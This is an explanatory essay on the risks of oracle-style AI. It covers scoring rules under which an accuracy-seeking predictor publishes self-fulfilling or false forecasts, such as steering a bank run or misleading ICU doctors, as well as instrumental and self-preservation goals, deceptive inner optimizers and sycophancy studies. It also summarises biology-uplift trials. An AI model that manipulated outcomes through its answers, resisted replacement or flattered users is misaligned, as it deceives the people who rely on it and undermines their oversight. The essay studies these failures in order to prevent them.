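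People can get more practical help from an oracle if they also accept answers they can check in a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described tests of small proteins meant to attach to five human target proteins. One target was PD-L1, which some tumors use to hold off the immune system. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of the 322 designs (10.9%) showed evidence of binding. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, while specialized biology models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test.

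A success rate of 10.9% is useful in drug discovery, though it would be terrible in a factual reference book, because laboratory tests can identify the 35 designs that work and chemists can discard the rest. A general AI may not be the best tool for this. Phoenix Technology's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Independently Design Protein Structures* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that the creators of RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, reported a success rate of 19%, though in a separate experiment. GPT-6 did better when it started from existing proteins. It redesigned the binding loops in six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound their targets.

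A laboratory test is weaker than a proof because it checks only the property researchers measured. A protein that binds PD-L1 in a dish may break down in the blood or damage healthy tissue, and Faisal stresses that such a protein is still far from being a working drug.

### When a true answer is dangerous

Checking that an oracle's answer is right doesn't ensure that people will use it well. Suppose a security engineer asks an oracle which flaw in a program would let a stranger take control of it. The engineer can easily check the answer on a test machine, but so can a criminal who asks the same question. Even if the engineer uses the answer to repair the program, every copy remains open to attack until its owner installs the repair.

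In *Information Hazards* (2011), Bostrom calls this kind of danger an information hazard, a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He distinguishes several types. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which can be dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out that certain facts are important, even if they were already public.

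Honesty and accuracy make an oracle more dangerous when someone wants to misuse it. A person who gets weapon instructions from an unreliable chatbot may waste months on a mistake that a reliable oracle would not make. Limiting the oracle to short answers only partly reduces the danger. If someone asks whether there is a cheap way to make a certain weapon, a bare "yes" is an idea hazard, because it shows that the search is worth continuing. A refusal may reveal almost as much if the oracle refuses only when the true answer is dangerous. To avoid this, it would have to refuse the whole category of questions, including those with harmless answers.

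### Do chatbots help novices with biology?

Biological weapons are the usual example of this danger, because a small group with the knowledge and skill of experts could cause enormous harm. Researchers have tested whether current chatbots supply that knowledge or skill. They compare people with access to a chatbot to people with only the internet, and call any improvement in the chatbot group's performance "uplift".

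Anthropic described one such trial in its 2025 safety report on the model Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who could also use Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. The groups were small, and a written plan does not show that its author could carry it out.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with chatbots did better than experts who had only the internet. The chatbots often scored higher on their own than the novices did with their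 help, so the novices were not getting everything they could from them. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The results were much weaker in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with chatbots or with only the internet during the summer of 2025. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modeled part of the work of producing a virus. Only 5.2% of the chatbot group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. These percentages represent four or five people in each group, far too few to reveal a modest difference. The chatbot group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically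 significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on practical skill, which is hard to learn from text. A novice may have a correct protocol and still contaminate the sample. This gives some protection against misuse of today's chatbots, but less against misuse of an oracle that could diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph. The laboratory trial also used models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026, so it is poor evidence that current models give novices little help.

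### Power for whoever asks

An oracle could also make its owner very powerful without giving anyone a weapon. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a safe oracle is easier to build than a safe autonomous AI, partly because people with opposing politics can agree on what an oracle should do. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would want to give an autonomous AI different values, but they would all want an oracle to stay in its box and answer accurately. As the paper puts it, the difference between Hitler and Gandhi is irrelevant to building a safe oracle. But that difference matters a great deal once the oracle is built, because it would answer either man equally well.

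Many answers are valuable only to people who have them before everyone else. An investor profits from a forecast that other investors haven't seen, and a general benefits from knowing an enemy's weak points only until the enemy finds out. The owner of the only superintelligent oracle could gain such advantages in finance, science, politics and war at once. Even without a misaligned AI, a government could use its oracle to predict which citizens would organize protests and arrest them first.

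The leading AI companies already have systems that the public can't use. Quanta Magazine reports that in September 2026, 10,000 AI agents running on one of OpenAI's unreleased models showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. This settled one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and a colleague were using a particular method on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Whether or not it did, a company with a private oracle could turn a rival's half-finished idea into a result before the rival could.

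Publishing every answer would prevent the owner from keeping these advantages, but it would also spread dangerous answers. Keeping those secret requires someone to decide which answers are dangerous, and that person gains power too. A board from several countries or institutions could make those decisions, though its members might disagree or leak secrets. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also warns that society could come to depend on the oracle so heavily that people would not dare to turn it off, whatever it did. The owner could then threaten to withhold answers.

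### Rules for choosing questions

Proposals for using an oracle safely include four rules about which questions to ask. A question should be specific, so that the oracle cannot satisfy its wording in a way nobody intended. People should be able to check the answer without trusting the oracle. They should also be able to reverse whatever they do in response, in case the check missed something. Finally, someone other than the person asking should approve the question in advance, because an exciting answer can make it hard to say no. The first three rules mostly guard against bad answers, while approval in advance is the main protection against misuse.

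"How can we cure cancer?" is too vague, because it doesn't say which cancer, in which patients, or how much harm to the rest of the body is acceptable. A better question would be "Which protein of fewer than 100 amino acids binds most tightly to PD-L1?" Chemists can make the protein and measure how well it binds. If it works, they can test it in cells, then in animals and then in a few volunteers, stopping whenever something goes wrong. A committee like the ethics committees that already approve drug trials could review the questions and reject any whose answers would be more useful for poisoning people than for treating them.

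Even this question does not follow the rules perfectly. Stopping a drug doesn't always undo the damage it has done, and a three-year trial will not reveal a side effect that appears after twenty. People could ask the oracle to predict such effects, but nobody could check the prediction in time. Still, the harm would begin with a few volunteers who had agreed to the risk, and doctors might notice it before millions of people took the drug.

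The question "How should we redesign the economy?" breaks all the rules. It is vague, and it asks for advice as well as facts. "Which tax laws would produce the highest median income in 2040?" is more specific, but nobody could check the answer until 2040, and even then they would not know what would have happened under other laws. A government could not easily reverse the change either, because by then companies would have closed, people would have moved, and those who had gained would fight to keep the new laws. A parliament could approve the question in advance, but if the answer ran to thousands of pages, its members would have little basis for deciding whether to follow it.

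The rules do allow smaller economic questions. A city could ask what would happen to employment if it made buses free for a year, try it, compare the result with similar cities and bring back fares if the policy failed. Many such trials could gradually improve an economy. People would learn less from them about national policies, which also affect prices, wages and migration in ways that a trial in one city does not. The rules therefore exclude some of the decisions on which people would most want advice, including emergency decisions that they must make at once and can't reverse.

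## Can a prediction change the event it predicts?

A prediction can change the event it predicts if people read it and act on it. A forecast of a traffic jam on one road can send drivers to another, and a forecast that a bank will fail can make its customers withdraw their money. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions "performative" if they influence the outcome they predict. In its main example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant may default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

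A performative prediction can be self-fulfilling, like the loan estimate, or self-defeating. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads a government to impose social distancing, which keeps cases low.

A prediction can change the event it predicts, which is a problem even for an honest oracle. A weather forecast doesn't affect the chance of rain tomorrow, so there is only one right answer. But suppose a newspaper publishes an oracle's estimate of the risk that a bank will fail this month. If the published risk is low, most customers leave their money in the bank and it fails with probability 20%. If the published risk is high, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 95%. An estimate of 20% would therefore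 be right, and so would an estimate of 95%. Both are fixed points, meaning forecasts that are right once people have read them and reacted.

Some questions have no fixed point, meaning no forecast that stays correct once people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Any forecast above 70% lowers this patient's risk to 20%, and any other forecast leaves it at 90%, so no forecast is correct. This can happen because the risk jumps at the 70% threshold. If the true probability changes continuously with the published one, at least one fixed point always exists.

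### How accuracy can reward a bank run

Developers could reward an oracle with the quadratic score, −(outcome − forecast)², which is the Brier score with a minus sign so that higher scores are better. This rule is strictly proper, which means that if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, the oracle gets its highest expected score only by reporting its real belief.

If an event has probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected quadratic score is −(*p* − *f*)² − *p*(1 − *p*). The first term penalizes error, and the second penalizes the event's uncertainty. When the forecast can't affect *p*, the second term is the same for every forecast, so the oracle can improve its score only by being more accurate. When the forecast does affect *p*, the oracle can also improve its score by making the event more predictable.

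Both bank forecasts are accurate, so neither has an error penalty. The expected score is −0.2 × 0.8 = −0.16 for publishing 20%, and −0.95 × 0.05 = −0.0475 for publishing 95%. An oracle that maximizes its score therefore publishes the 95% forecast of a run. It can do this without any ill will toward the bank, and anyone who checked its record later would find an accurate forecast.

The uncertainty penalty *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%, so a score-maximizing oracle favors certainty. This is sometimes good for the bank. If a reassuring forecast reduced the risk to 2%, its expected score would be about −0.02, and the oracle would reassure the public. But the oracle's choice depends on which outcome is easier to predict, which may be unrelated to what people want. Hudson notes, as an extreme case, that dead people are more predictable than living ones.

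Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove this preference. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, a forum post later developed into a paper, proves that no strictly proper rule leaves an oracle indifferent among all possible fixed points. This is because under such a rule, an honest forecaster's expected score must be a strictly convex function of the true probability. The graph of such a function bends upward, so it can't be flat, and some probabilities must give higher expected scores than others.

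Developers could choose a scoring rule with a lopsided curve. Under one strictly proper rule, an accurate forecast of *p* earns (1 − *p*)² on average, or 0.64 for the 20% forecast and 0.0025 for the 95% forecast. An oracle trained to maximize this score would choose the 20% forecast and keep the bank open. But its developers would have to decide, for every question, which outcome the oracle should promote. That decision may be easy for a bank run, but in an election it would reward the oracle for forecasts that help one candidate win.

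### The best-scoring forecast can be wrong

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that an oracle that maximizes its score often won't choose an accurate forecast. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with exactly one fixed point in which some other forecast has a higher expected score.

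Suppose a second bank's customers react more calmly. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the published risk raises the true risk by 2.5 points, and the only fixed point is 70%. The table shows what happens under the quadratic score.

| Published risk | True risk | Error penalty | Uncertainty penalty | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.2100 | −0.2100 |
| 80% | 72.5% | 0.0056 | 0.1994 | −0.2050 |
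| 90% | 75% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | −0.2100 |

The oracle does best by publishing 80%, which is wrong by 7.5 points. The error adds a small penalty, but the exaggeration more than makes up for it by making failure more certain. The forum post compares this to a trader who owns securities that pay out if an event happens. The trader may buy a few more at a loss if the purchase makes the event more likely, because that raises the value of the others.

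In the intensive care unit, an oracle maximizing the quadratic score would forecast exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger extra care. The patient's true risk would then be 90%, and the expected score would be −0.13. Any forecast above 70% would cut the risk to 20%, but its expected score would be below −0.41 because it would be so far off. The oracle would therefore score best by giving a false forecast that leaves the patient at the higher risk.

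Oesterheld and colleagues also give an upper limit on the error of the best-scoring forecast. For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic score, the error is at most the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the distance between the forecast and 50%. At the second bank, the influence is 0.25 and the forecast is 30 points from 50%, so the limit is 7.5 points, which equals the error in the table. With the same influence, the error on other questions could reach 12.5 points. According to the forum post, the maximum is smaller, about 5 points, under the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text.

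For yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can make the error as small as one likes, provided there is a limit on how strongly the forecast can influence the event. But these rules must penalize the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others. A model trained with one might predict very accurately near 67% and poorly near 50%. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an error below a certain minimum. When the forecast's influence is weak, this minimum grows roughly in proportion to that influence.

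Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds, each with five possible outcomes, to see how large the errors might be. They treated the forecast and the true probabilities as points in space and measured the straight-line distance between them. The average was 0.10, about the same as the distance produced by moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The worlds were artificial, so this average doesn't predict a real forecaster's error, but it suggests that large errors don't require a carefully constructed example.

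### Incentive and ability

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) offers a way to tell which questions have this problem. A causal influence diagram shows a system's decisions, its reward and the relevant parts of the world, with arrows from causes to effects. For a question-answering system, the decision is the answer. The reward depends on the question, the answer and the state of the world, so each has an arrow to the reward. If people read the answer and act on it, the answer also has an arrow to the state of the world.

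A system has an "intervention incentive" on some part of the world if controlling that part would raise the highest expected reward it could get. Everitt and colleagues prove that this is possible only if a path of arrows still leads from that part to the reward after they remove any arrows that bring the system information it has no use for. An oracle rewarded for accuracy can therefore have an incentive to control the event it forecasts, because the event determines whether the forecast was right. The arrow from the answer to the world represents its ability to do so.

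An oracle asked why a bank failed in 1929 can't change what happened. An oracle asked about tomorrow's rain has an incentive to control the weather, because its forecast would then score better, but its answer can't affect the rain. A flood forecast can affect the flood, because engineers may read it and lower a reservoir. A respected oracle that predicts a company's bankruptcy has both the incentive and the ability to influence the outcome, since investors may abandon the company. Developers can make the oracle safer by removing either the incentive or the ability, for example by rewarding it only for answers that nobody reads.

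The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and it is reliable only if people draw the right arrows. Someone who forgot about the engineers would wrongly classify the flood forecast as safe.

### Evidence from financial markets

The best evidence so far on how strongly people react to AI forecasts comes from the stock market. According to figures cited in notes from a seminar at Princeton (2026), 57% of investors use AI for stock analysis and research, and about a third of those use it to make final decisions to buy or sell.

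ChatGPT outages give researchers a natural experiment for testing whether the AI changes what investors do, which surveys can't show. According to Singapore Management University, research by its faculty found that trading volume fell by roughly 10% during outages. Outages at OpenAI have little to do with news about most companies, so trading probably fell because some investors trade less without the chatbot's help.

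Cheng, Hu and Li (2026) had language models from six providers predict stock returns from news headlines. Stocks on which the models disagreed more had higher trading volume and lower returns afterward. For large firms, disagreement also delayed the price reaction to earnings announcements. If most investors consulted the same oracle, they would no longer get conflicting forecasts, and that oracle's errors could move prices further.

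A study of more than 1.7 million stock-related queries to a Chinese AI platform, described by CUHK Business School, found that stocks tended to have higher returns on days when the AI gave positive answers that users found useful. This doesn't show that the answers raised prices, because good news about a company could cause both the positive answers and the higher returns.

These studies make it likely that AI answers already affect trading, but none shows an AI forecast making itself come true, or a model choosing its forecast for that purpose. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape events and still make forecasts that no efficient statistical test can distinguish from the true outcomes. People who judged an oracle only by its track record might therefore credit it with foresight when it had caused the events.

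### Asking about each option separately

The intensive care unit could avoid its problem by asking for two forecasts, one for what will happen if the patient gets extra care and one for what will happen without it. The true answers are 20% and 90%, and they stay true whichever option the doctors choose. Boeken and colleagues call these conditional forecasts. They show that conditioning makes a correct answer possible again if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition, which here is the choice of care. If reading the forecast also frightened the family into moving the patient to another hospital, two forecasts wouldn't be enough.

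But an oracle can still influence which option people choose. If it answers honestly, the doctors provide extra care, the risk is 20% and the expected quadratic score is −0.16. If it tells the truth about ordinary care but claims a 95% risk with extra care, the doctors withhold extra care, the risk is 90% and the expected score improves to −0.09. Nobody discovers the lie because no patient receives the extra care. The same problem arises when people ask an oracle to predict the results of several plans and then choose the one that looks best.

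Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that no symmetric scoring rule can solve this problem when there is a single forecaster and people always choose the option with the best forecast. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, so its designers don't have to specify which ones they want.

Boeken and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. Developers could reward the oracle mainly for good outcomes for the decision-maker, such as the patient's survival. This gives the oracle a reason to recommend the best option, but it requires a precise statement of what people want. Alternatively, developers could use the outcomes of many similar cases to estimate the uncertainty penalty and remove it, so that only errors count. The oracle would then gain nothing by steering doctors toward a predictable outcome, but it could still give false predictions about options they never tried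 without being penalized. The second method could work in a hospital with hundreds of similar patients, but not for a question about a war that will happen at most once.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation in a model that combines forecasts with audits.

### Making predictors compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more predictors and reward each with its own score minus the average score of its competitors, so the rewards always add up to zero. Making the outcome easier to predict raises everyone's score, so it gives no predictor an advantage.

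In the simplest version of the proposal, the decision-maker takes the most favorable forecast for each option, then chooses the option that looks best. Suppose one predictor falsely says the risk with extra care is 95%, while the other honestly says 20%. The doctors use the 20% forecast and provide extra care. The liar's forecast is off by 75 points, so its expected reward is −0.5625 and the honest predictor's is 0.5625. If both told the lie, the doctors would withhold extra care and both predictors would get zero, but either could then gain 0.5625 by switching to the truth. A predictor that made a bad option look good would also lose, because the doctors would choose that option and find out.

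Hudson proves that, with at least two predictors, it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, meaning that none can gain by changing only its own answers. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker chooses the option they would choose if they knew the true probabilities. The predictors may still be wrong about options the decision-maker doesn't choose, but the decision-maker can correct this by sometimes choosing at random among acceptable options. Hudson also proves that, among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can produce these incentives, so developers are unlikely to create them by accident.

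The theorem assumes that every predictor has the true probabilities and aims to maximize its own expected reward. Real predictors have different information and make mistakes. The proof also doesn't cover predictors with goals other than their scores. If two copies of a system both had the goal of getting the doctors to withhold extra care, they could give the same false forecast without losing any reward, because identical forecasts always earn zero.

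Hudson tested the method in a simulated environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker used the models' forecasts to choose actions. Hudson let training adjust the forecasts according to their effect on these choices, so that the models could learn to manipulate the decision-maker. Models trained without competition became accurate about the actions the decision-maker took, because their forecasts steered it toward predictable ones. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first but then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both accuracy and results kept improving.

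In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train manipulation out of models that had already learned it. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model worked better than removing the reward for manipulation. Hudson says the method still needs testing in more complex environments, especially with real data.

### Systems fitted to past data

These examples of manipulation all assume an oracle that seeks a high score and considers how its answer will affect the world. A predictor fitted only to past data might not do this. Training it on the bank failures of 2008 can't reward it for causing them, because they had already happened. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, argue that such a system may learn to match its forecasts to its beliefs without learning to improve its score by changing events.

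The two kinds of system would behave differently at the second bank, where the only fixed point is 70%. Suppose there are many similar banks, and developers refit the predictor each year to the latest failure rate. If it publishes 50% in the first year, 65% of the banks fail. It publishes 65% the next year, and about 69% fail. After a few more years the forecast is very close to 70%, and it is accurate. An oracle that maximized the quadratic score would publish 80% every year.

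Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way if the forecasts' influence is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. If the influence is too strong, retraining may never settle. In the intensive care unit, a forecast of 90% would lead to a death rate of 20%. The retrained model would then forecast 20%, which would lead to a death rate of 90%, and the forecasts would keep swinging between the two.

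When there are several fixed points, the starting forecast can determine which one the system reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a bank with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. Repeated retraining would gradually move a starting forecast of 50% down to 10%, and one of 70% up to 90%. Treutlein and Hudson consider retraining safer than letting an oracle choose the fixed point with the best score, because retraining does not select an outcome for its predictability. But chance can still lead to a bad outcome. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that, when forecasts are self-fulfilling, retraining can settle on the forecast with the largest average error.

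Training on past data also doesn't help if developers later select systems for their performance on live questions. Suppose a company runs a hundred versions of a forecaster and each year keeps the ten with the best scores. If some versions happen to make forecasts that push events toward more predictable outcomes, the company would be more likely to keep them, even though nobody had trained them to influence anything.

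## Could a question-answering system come to have goals of its own?

For safety purposes, a question-answering system has a goal if it chooses its answers for the effects they will have. A weather model prints the same forecast whether or not anyone will read it, but a system with a goal might change its answer after working out who would read it and what they would do. This doesn't require consciousness or desire. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio uses "seek" only as shorthand for AI systems behaving as if they were pursuing whatever their training rewarded.

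A question-answering system could develop goals that nobody programmed into it. This could happen because more power could help it answer accurately, because goal-directed reasoning helps it predict, because it imitates people, or because its developers reward it for pleasing users.

### Accuracy as a goal

Suppose a government asks an oracle to forecast the wheat harvest, and the oracle's only aim is to be accurate. More computing power would let it run finer simulations, and more satellites would give it better data. If its operators switch it off, it can't forecast anything. So even this harmless-sounding aim gives the oracle reasons to gain resources and stay in operation. Researchers call these instrumental goals, meaning goals that help achieve almost any other goal. Like the oracle that favored a bank run, this one would also benefit from an outcome that is easier to predict, such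 as a total crop failure.

The goals of an oracle that seeks accuracy would depend on what "accurate" means. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein (2023), in the forum post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, point out that an oracle maximizing its total accuracy over all questions would do best with a rapid stream of easy ones, while one minimizing its total error would do best if people stopped asking it questions. Either oracle might give a poor forecast now to change what people asked later.

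An oracle has no reason to acquire more computing power for later if only the current answer matters to it, because computing power that arrives next month can't improve today's forecast. Researchers call such a system myopic. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that a myopic predictor wouldn't turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its predictions unless it was predicting an agent that would. But myopia doesn't remove the incentive to make the current forecast come true.

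The argument also requires that training for accuracy produce a system that aims at accuracy. Developers adjust the network to make its answers more accurate, but the finished network may not represent accuracy as a goal. In the same way, a factory can calibrate a thermometer without giving it the goal of reading correctly.

Bengio thinks a self-preservation goal may explain how some AI systems behave when they learn that a new version will replace them. However, the 2026 incidents he mainly tries to explain involved agents that had tasks to finish and tools to use. These incidents are good evidence that training can produce goal-seeking behavior, but much weaker evidence about a system that has only ever had to answer questions.

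### Optimizers inside the model

Training is a kind of search. A procedure called gradient descent adjusts the billions of numbers in a network, step by step, to reduce its errors. This search might find a network that itself performs a search, comparing possible outputs by how well they serve some aim. Researchers call such a network an inner optimizer, and its aim may differ from the one the developers intended.

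Training a model to predict could produce an inner optimizer, because planning helps with prediction. A model predicts a chess champion's next move better if it can work out strong moves. Hubinger and colleagues add that a good predictor probably has to plan how it uses its computation, since it can't model the whole world in detail and must select which parts to focus on. Once a network can plan, further training could lead it to apply that ability to its own outputs.

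An inner optimizer with an unrelated aim might still predict well throughout training, because gradient descent would change it if it made errors. It would look like an excellent predictor to its developers until it had an opportunity to pursue that aim.

Hubinger and colleagues think predictors are less likely than most other AI systems to develop goals of their own. They argue that every good predictor needs a detailed model of the world, and once it has one, specifying the aim of predicting the next word takes very little extra information. Specifying "satisfy human preferences" takes much more, so training might more easily produce a network that has some simpler aim and only acts as if it cared about human preferences. Replacing prediction with a simpler aim would save little or no information.

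The network must also specify which data it is predicting, which could be "text that appeared on these websites between 2015 and 2022" or "whatever comes next in any stream of data like this one". This extra information makes an honest predictor more complex, and Hubinger and colleagues can't say whether a deceptive one would need less of it.

Gradient descent also changes a network gradually, which makes a fully formed schemer hard to reach. An early, clumsy version would sometimes misjudge whether it was still in training and distort a prediction, and gradient descent would then weaken whatever caused the error. A clumsy version might avoid this correction by predicting honestly until it could scheme competently, but that only means it would survive training if it arose. The same is true of a network that predicts perfectly in training and afterward prints only pictures of paperclips, and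 there is no particular reason to expect one.

Most experiments on this question use agents. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language-model agent reliably fetched the key it needed to unlock a door on the way to its goal. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, 75% of the agent's wasted moves went toward the key. An object that is usually worth having can therefore distract an agent from its task. But the researchers had given this agent a goal, so the result doesn't show that training on prediction alone would create one.

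### Drives copied from human writing

Language models first learn by imitating text, most of which people wrote while pursuing goals. Bengio argues that a model reproduces those goals along with the patterns in the text. Self-preservation and control over one's circumstances are among the most common themes in human writing, so a model may reproduce them without reasoning about what would be useful.

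A model can portray a drive without having one. It can continue a prisoner's diary without trying to escape, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. This distinction matters less for a chatbot, because developers train it to write as the same character, a helpful AI assistant, in nearly every conversation. If that character tries to avoid replacement, its answers will reflect this, whether or not anything behind the character has the same aim.

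Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether the text a model is trained on affects how it plays this character. They trained four language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text without most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added invented documents about AI systems to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

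The models then answered 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it pursue the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The invented documents covered situations like those in the first group of questions but not the second.

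| Training text | Situations in the added documents | Other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the first model's 45% is weak evidence of any inclination, and 51% is even closer to chance. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence, especially since the improvement carried over to situations the documents had not covered. The improvement also persisted through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with the good examples chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. Even the model with the bad examples behaved better than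 the ordinary one afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to remove in later training.

These models only answered questions, so the experiment comes closer than most to testing an oracle. But Tice and colleagues describe their test as a measure of how a model predicts an "AI assistant" will behave, which may differ from how the model itself would behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' predictions about their own conduct with their actual conduct on nine tests and found almost no correlation (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when the researchers showed the models the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked just as well (0.28). A model's answers to a questionnaire may therefore mostly reflect what it has learned about AI systems in general. Tice and colleagues also varied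 only the text about AI, so their experiment can't show whether a model picks up drives from the much larger body of writing about people.

### Rewards for pleasing users

Sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best-measured case of an oracle-like system doing something other than answering correctly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a test that uses 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly. A simulated user objects to the answer, for example with "That's wrong!", and the researchers count how often the model abandons it.

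Models also flatter people about their conduct. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), a study of 11 models using the ELEPHANT benchmark found that the models protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more than human advisers did, on average. In 48% of moral conflicts, the models supported whichever side the user took.

The usual explanation is preference training, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers adjust the model toward the kind people prefer. If people prefer agreement, the model learns to agree. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the highest-scoring ones. For example, a user might insist that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and 30 of 100 possible replies from the model might agree. If six of the ten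 highest-scoring replies agree, training the model to produce replies like those ten will push its rate of agreement from 30% toward 60%.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined how much of the problem starts there. They took three small models whose developers had published the version from after each stage of training, and measured how often each version dropped a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's opinions, and flattered a user who asked for personal advice.

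Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training increased it in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Models that had only learned to continue text already abandoned correct answers 59–78% of the time. The next stage, in which models imitate example conversations, made them less likely to abandon correct answers but more likely to flatter users and agree with their opinions. Yang and colleagues also found an internal pattern associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each set of training data activated it. In all three models, the four sets that activated it most strongly came from the example-conversation stage.

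These findings don't contradict the proof, which applies only when agreeable answers are overrepresented among the top-scoring answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that people favored validating answers only slightly on average, often when agreement was appropriate. Still, Yang and colleagues studied models with only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and companies that train much larger models more heavily on human approval may get a different result.

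If most sycophancy comes from imitation, it could simply be a habit, and it is poor evidence that reward gives models a goal of winning approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites research in which models reliably agreed with users who simply stated an opinion, while a user's claim to be an expert made almost no difference. A system that was working out how to please each person would probably take more account of who was asking. A habit of agreeing can still do harm, for instance when a model confirms a doctor's wrong diagnosis, but it doesn't lead a system to make plans. Bengio worries that larger models, trained for longer, will get better at searching for whatever earns approval, including ways of deceiving the people who judge them.

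### Why fitting past data might create no goals

The opposing argument is that training never rewards a pure predictor for affecting the world, because the events in its training data have already happened. For example, the forecaster fitted to the bank failures of 2008 could not have affected them.

This is visible in the mathematics. Let θ be one of the network's adjustable numbers, *f* its forecast, *y* the outcome and *L* the error. If the outcome depended on the forecast, a small change in θ would change the error at the rate

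d*L*/dθ = (∂*L*/∂*f* + ∂*L*/∂*y* × d*y*/d*f*) × d*f*/dθ.

The first term in the brackets is the effect of moving the forecast closer to the outcome, and the second is the effect of moving the outcome closer to the forecast. For past data, d*y*/d*f* is zero, so the second term disappears and the data provides no information to gradient descent about how to influence events. A network that skewed its wheat forecasts to move the market would make larger errors in training and gain nothing. A network that calculated its influence without using it would still waste capacity, because the calculation would never improve its score.

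This argument is strong for a system that learns only from a fixed record, but few of the systems people use learn only that way. Developers then train chatbots on human approval and on tasks that require action. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that a chatbot is still a predictor after this training, and just predicts the kind of text a helpful assistant would write. If the later training instead turns it into an agent, arguments about predictors no longer apply. Consequence-invariant training aims to prevent this by never letting the real-world effects of a system's answers influence which system developers select.

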